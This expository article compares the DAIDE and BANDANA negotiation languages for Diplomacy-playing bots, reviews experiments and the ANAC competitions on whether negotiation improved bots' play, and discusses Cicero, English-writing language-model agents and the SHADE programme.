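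With so many offers pending, a bot could easily accept two that conflict. Suppose England has a confirmed deal to support France into Belgium this spring with its North Sea fleet, and then accepts a German proposal to move the same fleet to Norway. The fleet can't carry out both orders. The Notary checks for such conflicts before it confirms a deal, so the earlier deal stands. Under DAIDE's rule, the later agreement would take precedence, and France might never find out that England had dropped the first.

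The check can also reveal secret deals to a careful bot. If Germany knows that both it and England have accepted the deal, but no confirmation arrives, Germany can infer that the deal conflicts with something already agreed. If Germany has no other deals, England must have made a secret promise to somebody about that fleet or about Norway.

A change on the board can also invalidate a confirmed deal. If a German attack dislodges the English fleet before it can give promised support, the deal lapses. The DAIDE specification leaves this case open.

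Bots can also send each other informal messages in any form their programmers have agreed on. Two bots could use these messages to declare an alliance, but the Notary ignores them, and none of them becomes a deal.

### One deal in both languages

Suppose England and France agree on the attack on Belgium and on an empty Channel for the rest of 1903. As a BANDANA deal, this has four elements:

| Element | Content |
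|---|---|
| Order commitment | (1903, spring, the French army in Picardy moves to Belgium) |
| Order commitment | (1903, spring, the English fleet in the North Sea supports that move) |
| Demilitarised zone | (1903, spring, {England, France}, {English Channel}) |
| Demilitarised zone | (1903, fall, {England, France}, {English Channel}) |

In DAIDE, England could propose it like this:

`PRP (AND (FOR (SPR 1903) (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))) (FOR (SPR 1903) (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))) (FOR (SPR 1903) (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH))) (FOR (FAL 1903) (DMZ (ENG FRA) (ECH))))`

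In DAIDE, an order commitment becomes an `XDO`, a zone becomes a `DMZ`, the dates go into `FOR`, and `AND` joins the parts. The dates raise the message to level 90, so Albert, which stops at level 30, can't handle even this modest deal. At level 30, England could leave out every `FOR` and merge the two zones, but the Channel would then stay closed until the powers agreed otherwise.

The meaning carries over less well, because a BANDANA demilitarized zone translated into DAIDE commits the powers to more than the original did. BANDANA's zone restricts only where the listed powers' own units go. If England is a listed power and the zone is the Channel, DAIDE's `DMZ` also forbids England to support an Italian fleet into it.

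BANDANA's demilitarized zone is also ambiguous. A 2018 paper by de Jonge and colleagues explains in prose that the listed powers may neither enter the provinces nor stay in them, but its formal condition covers only entering. In the notation used earlier for published orders, the condition requires that no order in O(*φ* *y*) by a power in *A* moves a unit into a province in *B*. If a French fleet is already in the Channel and holds there, France meets the formal condition but breaks the rule as the prose states it. Albert's conditions for DAIDE's `DMZ` have the same gap.

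A literal translation also goes wrong for holds. In BANDANA, a power that has promised to hold with a unit may have it support another unit instead, presumably because a supporting unit also stays where it is, so a partner who was counting on that loses nothing. DAIDE's `XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) HLD)` does not allow this substitution.

The difference can matter a great deal to the other party. Suppose Germany has an army in Belgium and gets England to promise that its North Sea fleet will hold this spring. Under BANDANA's rule, England can use the fleet to support a French attack on Belgium without breaking its promise. Germany would be wiser to ask for a specific support order, such as support for its own army in Belgium.

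### What a deal can't express

Most DAIDE press has no counterpart in BANDANA, though a bot can sometimes get part of the same effect by other means:

| DAIDE | Could a BANDANA deal replace it? |
|---|---|
| Peace (`PCE`) | Partly, with demilitarised zones around each side's territory |
| Alliance (`ALY`) | Partly, with orders for a joint attack |
| Alternatives (`ORR`, `CHO`) | Partly, with separate proposals that conflict |
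| Conditions (`IFF`) | Only if both sides can commit to their parts now |
| A promise not to give an order (`NOT (XDO …)`) | Only by promising a different order, or a zone if the order is a move |
| Queries (`QRY`) | No |
| Accusations (`EXP`) | No |
| Explanations (`WHY`, `POB`) | No |
| Convoys (`CTO`, `CVY`) | No |

The substitute for peace is clumsy but precise. For each movement phase, England and France need one zone that keeps France out of London, Liverpool and Edinburgh, and another that keeps England out of Brest, Paris and Marseilles. Covering two years takes eight zones. France could still help Germany attack London, because a zone doesn't restrict support.

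BANDANA may handle alternatives better than DAIDE. When France accepts a DAIDE `ORR` that offers two plans for Belgium, the powers still have to settle which plan to follow. A BANDANA bot can instead send the plans as two separate proposals. France accepts the one it prefers, and once the Notary confirms it, the other can no longer be confirmed because it requires different orders from the same units. This works only when the plans conflict. If England offered support in either of two places, using a different fleet for each, France could accept both offers and get both supports.

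The loss of conditions about the future limits the deals players can propose. England, for example, can't offer to support Russia next spring on the condition that Russia builds no fleet this winter. It could propose a deal that combines its support with a specific Russian build, such as an army in Moscow, but Russia may not yet know whether it will have a build at all.

Bots could in principle send each other queries and accusations as informal messages, but only if their programmers had agreed on a format. DAIDE was designed to solve this problem. An informal agreement to convoy an army would be useless, because BANDANA inherits DipGame's list of orders, which has no convoy order.

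### Promises that players must keep

The Notary records a BANDANA deal, which makes it official only in the sense that nobody can deny having made it. The Notary doesn't submit anyone's orders, so in the framework itself a bot can get a confirmation for a support and then order something else, just as a human player can.

In the Diplomacy league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which used BANDANA and ran in 2017, 2018 and 2019, players had to obey their confirmed deals. This was a rule of the tournament, though people who read about the competition sometimes take it for a feature of BANDANA.

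The rule lets France treat the English support in the Belgium deal as certain. The French attack can't succeed without that support, so without the rule, France's chance of taking Belgium would be no better than the chance that England keeps its promise. France would have to estimate that chance from England's past conduct and present interests.

Fabregues and Sierra wanted researchers to use DipGame to build agents that track who honours their agreements and model trust, honour and reputation from what they see. The ANAC rule removes that task and leaves only the task of finding deals that are worth making and that the other side will accept. This is a defensible choice for a competition in negotiation algorithms, since a bot that found excellent deals would otherwise lose to one that merely lied well. But it makes the results weak evidence of how the same bots would do in ordinary Diplomacy.

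A rule that players must keep their agreements probably also needs a language about as small as BANDANA's. Organisers can require a player to submit a particular order, but to require DAIDE bots to honour a `PCE` or an `ALY`, they would first have had to write the definitions that the DAIDE specification lacks.

Players may be able to escape even dated promises about orders and provinces. For example, if England has promised France a support from the North Sea in the fall, it could move the fleet to Norway in the spring. The promised order would then be impossible, and if a deal's validity depends only on the position on the board, England would have escaped its promise without disobeying it. France can guard against this by adding a commitment that the fleet will hold in the spring.

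## Did negotiating in a formal language make bots play better?

Negotiating in a formal language usually helped bots only a little, and often not at all. In the most informative experiment, bots gained about three times as many supply centres from being programmed not to attack one another as they did from negotiating. In three years of a competition that used BANDANA's language, no entrant met the organisers' standard for beating the same bot without negotiation. All these bots used the languages of DipGame or BANDANA, so the results are only indirect evidence about DAIDE.

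### D-Brane and the price of a favour

De Jonge and Sierra's bot D-Brane won the 2015 Computer Diplomacy Challenge, a contest between bots. Its strategic module looks for the best orders that keep the promises D-Brane has already made. Its negotiation module looks for further promises worth making. It searches a tree of possible deals, in which each branch adds another commitment, and estimates how well each party would do if everyone complied. The tree is far too large to search fully in the time allowed, so D-Brane sends proposals while still searching.

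A search that counts only the centres gained this turn will find few deals, because both sides have to gain at once. Both sides could gain in the 1903 position, where England and France could each support the other into a German centre. Suppose it is now fall and only the attack on Belgium is possible. England's support would give France a centre and England nothing, so England has no reason to agree.

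D-Brane deals with this by giving credit for favours. It counts each support owed as 0.4 or 0.6 of a supply centre. If England and France both use the lower rate, England gains 0.4 for its support, and France gains a centre but owes 0.4, a net gain of 0.6, so the deal is now worth making for both. DAIDE's `XOY`, by contrast, doesn't include a value for the debt.

The rate also determines how patient D-Brane is. At 0.6, two owed supports are worth more than a centre. At 0.4 it takes three.

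### Peace was worth more than negotiated orders

De Jonge and Sierra tested D-Brane against DumbBots, which don't negotiate, in four modes. The D-Branes either negotiated or didn't, and either had a standing agreement not to attack one another or didn't. Each mode without negotiation had 500 games, and each mode with it had 200. When three of the seven players were D-Branes, they jointly owned this many supply centres on average:

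| | Without negotiation | With negotiation | Effect of negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing peace | 24.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 |
| Standing peace | 28.4 | 29.6 | +1.2 |
| Effect of peace | +3.5 | +5.2 | |

If all seven players were equally good, three of them would own an average of 14.6 of the 34 centres between them. The three D-Branes averaged 24.9 without peace or any messages, so most of their success came from choosing good orders.

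That left the DumbBots with about nine centres at most, which limits how much cooperation could add. But that limit doesn't explain why peace did so much better than negotiation. Peace added 3.5 of those nine centres, or 38%. Negotiation then added 1.2 of the remaining 5.6, or 21%. Without peace, negotiation brought no gain, and the loss of half a centre may be chance.

The most likely reason is that a negotiated order covers one unit in one turn. England can support France into Belgium in the spring and attack Brest in the fall without breaking its promise. So France still needs a unit to guard Brest, and England may have strengthened a future enemy. With a standing peace, both can attack the DumbBots with units they would otherwise keep on guard. Taking a centre from another D-Brane also leaves the D-Branes' joint total unchanged, so fighting each other wastes effort.

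De Jonge and Sierra's experiment measured how much peace helps players who already have it. They programmed the peace into the D-Branes, which always kept it. No D-Brane had to propose peace, decide whether to believe a proposal or decide whether to keep an agreement, and all of them had the same definition of an attack. The result therefore doesn't show that a bot could gain 3.5 centres by sending its neighbours `PCE`, DAIDE's proposal of peace.

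The joint total also makes peace look a little better than it is. The three D-Branes' 28.4 centres come to about 9.5 each, but a power needs 18 to win alone. To get there, a bot would have to attack its partners sooner or later, which these D-Branes couldn't do.

### DipBlue, SillyNegoBot and the other negotiators

Ferreira and colleagues reported a similar result for DipBlue, which negotiates peace, alliances and orders in DipGame's language. Negotiation improved the results of allied bots when they trusted each other fully. When some of them betrayed their allies, a bot that kept track of trust was harmed less. Full trust among allies is close to the peace that de Jonge and Sierra built into D-Brane, so in both studies cooperation helped when the partners were sure to be reliable.

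The size of the benefit is hard to compare across bots because DipBlue, D-Brane and the negotiating agent that Fabregues built for DipGame had different strategic modules and played in different line-ups. A few supports may help a weak player a lot when the other players are also weak, but a strong player may have little left to gain. A ranking of the three by their published results would mostly reflect these differences.

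SillyNegoBot's design suggests how peace might affect a bot's moves. Polberg and colleagues describe a bot that consists of nine smaller programs. Six "Ambassadors" each handle one opposing power, and an "Arbitrator" settles conflicts, such as when several Ambassadors each propose attacking the power they handle. A program called the "Mother" chooses the orders. The Ambassadors send the Mother information about who is allied with whom, which it uses to estimate threats. A peace agreement can therefore change where every unit goes, even though it doesn't mention any unit.

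The Ambassadors also score how much they like each power, and they stop negotiating with any power whose score is below a configured threshold. This rule is risky in Diplomacy, where a recent attacker may be the only neighbour able to help.

A bot could also negotiate in a sophisticated way and still play poorly. *Agent Madoff*, in its survey of earlier bots, describes one called Diplomat (not the Israeli program of the same name) that treated negotiation as trade and held a simulated auction among the powers involved in a deal. It reportedly played worse than DumbBot.

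Another bot in the survey, Diplominator, based its rules on those of banks. It judged a power's creditworthiness by how often the power had helped it, or by how often the power had attacked when it had the chance. It also set a credit limit, so that it stopped helping a power that never helped in return. D-Brane's credit for favours needs similar protection, since a BANDANA deal can't oblige France to return an unspecified favour.

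### The 2017 competition

The Diplomacy league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) made bots easier to compare by having entrants write only a negotiation algorithm. Every bot chose its orders with D-Brane's strategic module, which always obeyed confirmed deals. If one entrant did better than another, the difference should have come from its deals or from chance.

IIIA-CSIC lists four entrants in 2017: Frigate, Agent Madoff, DDAgent and NaiveThinkerG. According to the 2018 paper by de Jonge and colleagues, the tournament had 110 games, and none of the four did significantly better than D-Brane did without negotiating. The organisers therefore decided the winner by counting how many of each agent's proposals the Notary had confirmed. Frigate had 372 and Agent Madoff had 170, or about 3.4 and 1.5 per tournament game.

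Frigate won even though a bug prevented it from accepting proposals, so it could only make them. Two Frigates would never have reached an agreement, because each would have ignored everything the other proposed.

Agent Madoff shows how an entrant might decide what to accept. Its designer, Tan Hao Hao, gave it a formula for each type of order. When a power asks for support to move into an occupied province, Madoff accepts with this probability:

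0.2 F + 0.1 (1 − S) + 0.5 (1 − N) + 0.1 S′ + 0.1 F′

All the terms run from 0 to 1:

- F is how friendly the power asking for help has been, and F′ is the same for the power under attack.
- S is the strength of the power asking for help, based on its supply centres, and S′ is the strength of the power under attack.
- N is how much Madoff needs the supporting unit for something else. It is 1 if the unit was going to support another of Madoff's own units and 0.5 if it was only going to hold.

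Suppose Agent Madoff plays England, and France asks England's North Sea fleet to support an attack on the German army in Belgium. France has been as friendly as possible (F = 1), Germany has been as hostile as possible (F′ = 0), they have equal numbers of centres, and the fleet was going to hold. The two strength terms add up to 0.1, and the probability is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.25, or 0.55. If the fleet was needed to support another English unit, the probability falls to 0.30.

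If Germany has been just as friendly as France, the probability rises from 0.55 to 0.65, when it should fall because England would be helping to attack a friend. Tan calls F "hostility", but adds 5 points to a power's score when it supports Madoff and subtracts 10 when it takes one of Madoff's provinces, so a high score means friendship. The last term therefore seems to have the wrong sign. The formula for moving into an occupied province has the same fault, with a larger weight of 0.3.

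The formula also leaves out the most important factor, which is what England gets from the deal. It doesn't consider whether the attack will succeed, whether England would be better off with France in Belgium, or whether France is offering anything in return. Half of the probability depends on whether the fleet has something better to do. An agent like this will often give help for nothing, which benefits an opponent like Frigate.

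### No winner in 2018

For 2018, the organisers turned the league into a challenge in which entrants had to beat the standard agent that came with BANDANA. According to IIIA-CSIC, none did.

In their 2018 paper, De Jonge and colleagues tested whether cooperation mattered at all in games between these bots. They concluded that forming coalitions and coordinating moves were essential to the game, so the entrants in both years had missed an available benefit.

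How much a coalition can gain also depends on which powers are in it. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020) explain in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019* that the organisers made the 2019 challenge a little easier by always giving the negotiating agents powers known to work well together.

### Oslo A and the benefit of only asking

The 2019 challenge had two rounds. In the first, each of the five entrants played with three copies of itself against three D-Branes that didn't negotiate. In the second, the entrants played one another. To win, an agent had to outperform D-Brane in the first round and beat all its opponents in the second.

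All five entrants failed the first round, scoring between 14.47 and 14.75, while D-Brane scored 15.15. Aydoğan and colleagues suggest that the agents weren't cooperative enough to strike a good deal even with copies of themselves.

The most informative of these scores is that of Oslo A, an agent by Liora Zaidner and colleagues. It could make proposals, but bugs prevented it from accepting them or making counter-proposals. In the first round its only possible partners were its own copies, so it never made a deal. This made it an accidental control, because it chose its orders with D-Brane's module but had no agreements. It scored 14.62, about half a point below D-Brane. Bad deals can't explain that gap, so it must come from chance or some other difference in the conditions.

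The other four entrants were all within 0.15 of Oslo A, which made no deals, so their deals seem to have had almost no effect in the first round.

The second round was quite different. One entrant, Biu3141, was too slow to take part, and the organisers filled the field with two agents from earlier years:

| Agent | Average score | Its proposals that others accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo A | 6.68 | 4,393 |
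| D-Brane without negotiation | 5.56 | None |
| DipBrain | 5.06 | 4,373 |
| Saitama | 4.88 | 9,091 |
| GamlBot (earlier year) | 4.79 | Not listed |
| BackstabAgent | 4.20 | 6,585 |
| M@sterMind (earlier year) | 2.83 | Not listed |

The scores add up to 34, so they are evidently supply centres. An equal share would be 4.86. Oslo A beat D-Brane by 1.12 centres, or 20%. The margins of error, 0.31 for Oslo A and 0.27 for D-Brane, are too small to explain the difference.

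Aydoğan and colleagues read Oslo A's source code and found a very simple strategy. At the start of each round of negotiation, Oslo A used D-Brane's module to work out which moves it would make if there were no agreements. It then asked the other players to support those moves. Such a deal could hardly hurt Oslo A, since it was going to make the moves anyway and, because of the bugs, never promised the other players anything.

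The other agents did agree to help Oslo A, and this hurt their own results, because the total is fixed at 34 centres and each one Oslo A gained left one fewer for the rest. D-Brane, which couldn't grant support to anyone, finished above every negotiator except Oslo A. This supports the organisers' view that many of the deals harmed the agents who made them, although the first round's results don't.

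Oslo A's strategy works only while other agents are generous. If every agent is Oslo A, they all make requests that none of them accept, as the first round had shown.

Because no agent had met both conditions, the organisers again gave the prize to the one with the most accepted proposals. That was Saitama, by Ryohei Kawata, who had also written Frigate with Katsuhide Fujita. Zaidner's team received an honourable mention. But the number of accepted proposals is a poor measure of how well an agent negotiated, because the results depended on what the agents asked for and what they gave away. Saitama had more than twice as many accepted proposals as Oslo A but ended with 1.8 fewer centres. BackstabAgent had the second most and did worse than all the other new entrants in the round. Oslo A and DipBrain had almost the same number, but Oslo A had 1.62 more centres.

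### Why negotiation helped so little

One possible explanation is that BANDANA's language is too limited. It has no word for peace, the form of cooperation that helped the D-Branes most. Demilitarised zones are a clumsy substitute, so a richer language might well have made peace easier to negotiate.

But the competitors left much of their language unused, so a more expressive one wouldn't have helped them. Oslo A gained more than a centre with the simplest kind of message, a request for support. Every BANDANA promise has a date, so the agents could make proposals for future turns, but most never did.

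A better explanation is that bots tend to make deals only for the current turn. Aydoğan and colleagues point out that two players can seldom both benefit directly from cooperating in the same turn. One usually has to help now and wait for the other to return the favour. An agent that considers only the current turn either rejects such deals or, like Agent Madoff, accepts them without asking for anything in return.

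Longer plans may still not be enough. D-Brane could value a favour that another power would return later, but negotiation added only 1.2 centres with peace and none without it. Its fixed rates may have been too crude. A French promise of help is worth more if France has a fleet next to England's next target than if all its armies are in Spain, but D-Brane would value the promise at 0.4 in either case.

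Weak programming certainly contributed to the poor results. The most successful negotiators of 2017 and 2019 couldn't accept a proposal, and Aydoğan and colleagues found that many of the agents seemed to have bugs. They also doubt that the competition gave teams enough time to design a sophisticated Diplomacy agent, so the results partly reflect how much work teams could do before the deadline.

The strength of D-Brane's strategic module made all this harder, because a deal helps an agent only if it leads to something better than the orders the module would have chosen alone. Each deal also restricts the module, which must obey it even if a better order turns up later in the negotiation. Oslo A avoided this restriction by asking only for help with moves it had already chosen. Its result also shows that the baseline could be beaten, so D-Brane's strength can't be the whole explanation.

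The results suggest that the agents were more of a problem than the language. They had trouble working out which promises were worth making, and would have had the same trouble in DAIDE.

### What the results can say about DAIDE

None of these studies compared DAIDE's press levels. Comparing them would require having one bot play the same opponents at levels 0, 10, 20 and 30 without changing its strategic module. Albert would be suitable because it can play at all four levels.

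The standing peace in the D-Brane experiment is closest to DAIDE's `PCE`, from level 10, and the negotiated orders are closest to `XDO` and `AND`, from levels 20 and 30. If the experiment's results held in DAIDE, a bot would get most of the benefit of negotiating from level 10, the lowest level with any press, and more expressive proposals would help only between powers already at peace.

The pattern might not hold, because bots by different programmers can have different rules for what breaks a peace, as in the example of the Turkish fleet in the Adriatic. The peace might then end after a few turns, and the bots might lose the 3.5 centres.

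Oslo A's method of asking for support would work almost unchanged in DAIDE. A bot could choose its moves and then send its neighbours a `PRP (XDO …)` for each support it wanted. But a neighbour that replied `YES` could still order something else, and it would have good reason to do so if it had given help for a few turns and received none.

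## What does DAIDE leave out, and what do agents that write English use instead?

Below level 8000, where free text begins, DAIDE players can't give a reason from outside the game, state a probability or make a friendly remark. They can often combine tokens to express other ideas that have no token of their own. Agents that write English don't have these limits, but their readers have to work out what, if anything, the agents have promised.

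### Six sentences that are hard to put into DAIDE

| In English | Nearest DAIDE wording | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "I won't attack you, because we're playing again next month." | `FCT (PCE (ENG FRA))` | The reason |
| "I'm 70% sure that Russia will attack Norway." | `THK (XDO ((RUS AMY STP) MTO NWY))` | The probability |
| "If nobody cuts your support in the fall, you can have Holland." | An `IFF` that rules out every attack that could cut it | Nothing, but the list may be very long |
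| "Your fleet in Brest may enter the Channel, but any fleet you build must stay out." | `DMZ (FRA) (ECH)` | The exception for the fleet in Brest |
| "If you ever break a promise to me, I'll help Germany." | An `IFF` about one particular promise | All the other promises |
| "Nice move! And sorry about last year." | `SRY`, in reply to an accusation | The compliment, and the chance to apologise first |

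Players can give some reasons, as long as they are about the game. Suppose England refuses to support France into Belgium because it has promised Russia not to. At level 120, it can show France its acceptance of the Russian proposal:

`FRM (ENG) (RUS) (YES (PRP (NOT (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL)))))`

England has to volunteer its reason for refusing, because the DAIDE specification doesn't let France use `WHY` to ask about a refusal. If the real reason is England's reputation among people it plays with every month, DAIDE has no token that comes close to expressing it.

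DAIDE can express three degrees of confidence, with `FCT`, `THK` and `IDK`. It has numbers, but no way to attach one to a belief. Its ways of expressing commitment are similarly limited. England can insist on an order with `INS`, propose it with `PRP`, or send `THK (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) HLD))` to say what it expects to do without committing itself. It can't say that the fleet will hold unless something better comes up.

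Promises that depend on whether a move succeeds look impossible at first, because `SUC` and `BNC` appear only in the server's reports. But a successful move changes the position, and players can refer to positions with `OCC`. England can offer to support a French army in Belgium in the fall if it gets there in the spring:

`IFF (FOR (FAL 1903) (OCC (FRA AMY BEL))) THN (PRP (FOR (FAL 1903) (XDO ((ENG FLT NTH) SUP (FRA AMY BEL)))))`

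They can even distinguish a failed attack from one that France never made, by joining the spring order and the absence of a French army in the fall:

`AND (FOR (SPR 1903) (XDO ((FRA AMY PIC) MTO BEL))) (NOT (FOR (FAL 1903) (OCC (FRA AMY BEL))))`

A cut support is harder to rule out, since it may not show in the resulting position. If the French army in Munich is to support an attack on Kiel, armies in six other neighbouring provinces could cut the support, and each could belong to any of six powers, so ruling them all out takes 36 `XDO`s. A promise for the current turn needs fewer, because everyone can see which units are nearby.

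### General descriptions, penalties and apologies

DAIDE has almost no words for "any" or "every", and the token `UNT`, for a unit of either type, works only inside `OCC`. Players can still make some general promises by listing the cases. If France wants England to build no fleets this winter, there are only three places to mention:

`PRP (AND (NOT (XDO ((ENG FLT LON) BLD))) (NOT (XDO ((ENG FLT EDI) BLD))) (NOT (XDO ((ENG FLT LVP) BLD))))`

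To express the condition that Turkey has at least 14 supply centres, DAIDE players can write `CHO (14 34)`, followed by an `SCD` that gives Turkey each of the 34 centres in turn. The list takes 243 tokens, while English speakers can state the condition in five words.

Listing units can't express "any fleet you build", because DAIDE identifies a unit only by its owner, type and province. Once a new French fleet has left Brest, its description doesn't distinguish it from an old one, and `DMZ` keeps both out of the Channel.

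Most threats are easy to state. England could even threaten to throw the game to Turkey:

`IFF (XDO ((FRA FLT BRE) MTO ECH)) THN (INS (SLO (TUR)))`

Putting a penalty into an agreement is harder. Suppose England wants France to stay out of the Channel, and wants Belgium as compensation if France enters anyway. The obvious wording is:

`PRP (AND (DMZ (FRA) (ECH)) (ORR (DMZ (FRA) (ECH)) (SCD (ENG BEL))))`

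In logic, "A, and either A or B" is equivalent to A alone, so a bot that simplified the message would discard the penalty. A bot that treats a package as the sum of its parts, as Albert does, would keep the penalty. England could avoid the problem by proposing the two parts separately.

DAIDE cannot express a general penalty for broken promises. The condition in an `IFF` must be an arrangement, and no arrangement means "you broke your word". `EXP` comes closest, but it is a message, not an arrangement, and players use it to accuse a power over one particular statement.

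DAIDE provides for apologies only as replies to accusations. An unprompted `SRY` would have to quote an accusation that nobody had made. A server would probably let it through, since its grammar is correct, but Albert was designed to ignore replies of that kind. DAIDE has no way to express compliments, jokes or good wishes.

### What people say in real games

How much these gaps matter depends on what people want to say. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that most Diplomacy messages are about past, current or future turns, alliances, or third parties, and only a few are unrelated to the game. This seems to suit DAIDE, which has tokens for all three subjects.

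DAIDE has no direct way to ask "Did Turkey talk to you?", one of the paper's examples. France would have to guess what Turkey said to England, as in `QRY (SND (TUR) (ENG) (PRP (PCE (ENG TUR))))`, and send another query for each further possibility.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also measured how specific people are. They had annotators translate messages from human games into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a general notation that reduces a sentence to its concepts and the roles that people and things play in them. The annotators worked through 8,878 utterances, ranging from a word to several sentences:

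| Result of annotation | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No move intended, such as "Lemme think about your idea" | 4,412 | 50% |
| Missing details, such as which unit will move | 3,306 | 37% |
| Agreement to something the utterance doesn't name | 562 | 6% |
| Complete information | 598 | 7% |

DAIDE could carry more than 7% of human press, but people would have to be far more explicit than they usually are. A player who says "I'm moving to Brest" usually knows which unit will move and could name it. Even "Lemme think about your idea" has a rough equivalent at level 130, where `IDK` in reply to a proposal means that the power is undecided.

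The annotators started from DAIDE's vocabulary, which had words for allying, building, moving and convoying. Wongkamjan and colleagues added others, including "betray", "lie", "fear", "expect", "threaten", "warn", "prevent" and "possible", along with ways to mark a purpose or a condition. These additions fill several of the gaps in DAIDE by letting an annotator record that Russia may attack, that England fears it, or that France is moving to prevent something. AMR also lets an annotator leave out a unit's type, position or nationality, whereas a DAIDE order without them is a syntax error.

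### Does friendly talk help?

Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, looked at style as well as content. They used a language model to label messages from 4,000 games on the website webDiplomacy with eight tactics, then compared each player's use of a tactic with the supply centres that player gained in the same year. The last column is an assessment of DAIDE's tokens against their definitions:

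| Tactic | Correlation with centres gained | Can players do this in DAIDE? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves and plans | 0.24 | Mostly |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | No |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | Mostly |
| Reasoning | 0.18 | Partly, with `WHY` and its answers |
| Apologising | 0.18 | Only when accused |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | No |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | Partly, by promising not to attack |
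| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | Only opinions about arrangements |

DAIDE is strongest in talk about moves, which has the highest correlation. It has no tokens for rapport, which has the second highest. Apologies, compliments and personal thoughts were rare in the messages, so their absence from DAIDE would affect fewer conversations.

All eight correlations are positive partly because players who write more use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues adjusted for message length, discussing moves (0.54) and building rapport (0.51) had the largest positive effects, while reassurance and sharing information had negative effects. This doesn't prove that rapport wins centres, because a player whose alliance is going well has more reason to be friendly and would also be gaining centres.

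### Cicero plans in moves and writes in English

Most research had moved away from DAIDE by the time agents could hold such conversations. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) dates the change to 2019, when DipNet applied neural networks to the game without press. DipNet led to the first agents that were competitive with people. In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which added negotiation in free-form English. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

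Cicero still uses something like a formal language internally. It uses the board and the conversation to predict what the other players will do, then plans moves that would benefit both itself and its partner. Its language model receives a set of planned moves, such as a French fleet moving from the Mid-Atlantic to Portugal, and writes a message consistent with them. A DAIDE bot could send the same plan as a series of `XDO`s, but Cicero shows the other players only the English message.

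In 2007 David Norman told Burgess that he expected bots to compete with people by outplaying them "in the parts of the game they are good at". He thought they would struggle to empathise with an ally or talk about anything but the game, and said he would be very surprised if a bot could play like a human by 2029.

The first prediction describes Cicero well. Cicero won 20 of the 24 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran between it and people. But only 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people to change their moves succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade one another. The second prediction is harder to judge. Players in the online league didn't know they were facing a program, while those in the 24 games did, and their accuracy at identifying it rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end, on a scale from 0 to 1.

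Communicating in ordinary English made little difference when Cicero played against copies of itself. In 180 games, Wongkamjan and colleagues let three of the seven copies communicate in one of three ways: in ordinary English, with only the messages about game actions, or with random messages from old games. The copies limited to game actions did best, but they gained only 0.2 centres more than those with random messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance, whereas playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

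This is the closest thing to a test of whether a player loses much by talking only about moves and alliances. Cicero did not lose much, but the result may differ for people, who respond to friendliness and remember insults, and for an agent that is better at persuasion.

Agents that write English don't necessarily use its advantages, either. Li and colleagues gave three fairly small language models (8 to 24 billion parameters) 1,000 situations from human games and asked them to reply to the last message. The models mostly made confident proposals with stock phrases about working together, whereas the people in those games hedged, joked, teased and changed their minds. Training on 18,420 messages from players who were gaining centres brought the models closer to human style, but they still offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Much larger models may do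 better.

Wongkamjan and colleagues surveyed players after games with Cicero. Players disagreed with the statement "I enjoy talking with the AIs" in 52% of the 42 responses and agreed in 14%.

### Did the bots in the DARPA programme use DAIDE?

DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded an 18-month programme on Diplomacy called SHADE (Stabilizing Hostilities through Arbitration and Diplomatic Engagement). According to Cunningham, seven teams built bots, and the programme ended with a tournament in which two people played against five of the bots. The teams worked with DAIDE, but it is unclear whether the tournament bots negotiated in it.

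The software is the strongest evidence that they did. SHADE-AI's parser handles the language up to level 130, and its documentation links to a working document for enhancements to DAIDE. A copy of the code describes the SHADE-AI project as a place to store a "universal communication specification", which bots from seven teams would have needed in some form. Wongkamjan and colleagues, whose work DARPA funded, also thank six people for setting up "DAIDE baselines" and two others for discussing how to map DAIDE to English.

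Cunningham's article refers to a "built-in language" in which players record their alliances and troop movements. Ordinary Diplomacy has no such language for alliances, so this may be a garbled description of DAIDE, which the article doesn't name.

The University of Maryland group, led by Jordan Boyd-Graber, instead set out to build agents that communicate in natural language. Its members also worked on ALLAN-DIP's *diplomacy_translation*, which uses an OpenAI language model to translate between English and DAIDE. This would let a person negotiate in English with a bot that can use only DAIDE.

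The translator's documentation is frank about its problems. The developers had too few examples, and most of the complete DAIDE messages their annotators had written didn't pass SHADE-AI's parser. The model sometimes repeated its instructions or produced a translation unrelated to the message. Even the documentation's own example is faulty:

`PRP ((RUS FLT ION) CVY (TUR AMY TUN) CTO TRI)`

The order needs an `XDO` in front of it, which the specification's editors also left out of their level 50 example. Evidently, people and language models can easily write messages that look like DAIDE but that a strict server would reject.

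Most likely, some SHADE bots could exchange DAIDE messages, at least during development, while others used English, with translation between them. Nobody seems to have published an account that settles the question.

DAIDE press has since become rare in new agents, and none from 2025 or 2026 seems to depend on DAIDE to negotiate. ALLAN-DIP's *chiron_utils*, a toolkit for building Diplomacy bots, includes a simple bot that sends every opponent a proposal of randomly chosen legal moves, but the documentation doesn't specify the proposals' format. Other programs in the toolkit use language models to give players written advice. The language models in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) negotiate in English.

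### What the reader of an English message has to work out

Programs that negotiate in English have to identify a power's promises in its messages before they can check whether it kept them, a problem that DAIDE avoids.

The parser that Wongkamjan and colleagues trained to find promises converts English messages into AMR. They scored how closely its output matched the annotators' versions, from 0 to 100. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8. Training it on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9, and identifying each message's sender and recipient, along with other adjustments, raised it to 66.6.

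They then used the parser to look for broken commitments and had experts check 4,792 messages. The parser flagged 39 messages, 20 correctly and 19 wrongly, and missed eight others that contained broken commitments.

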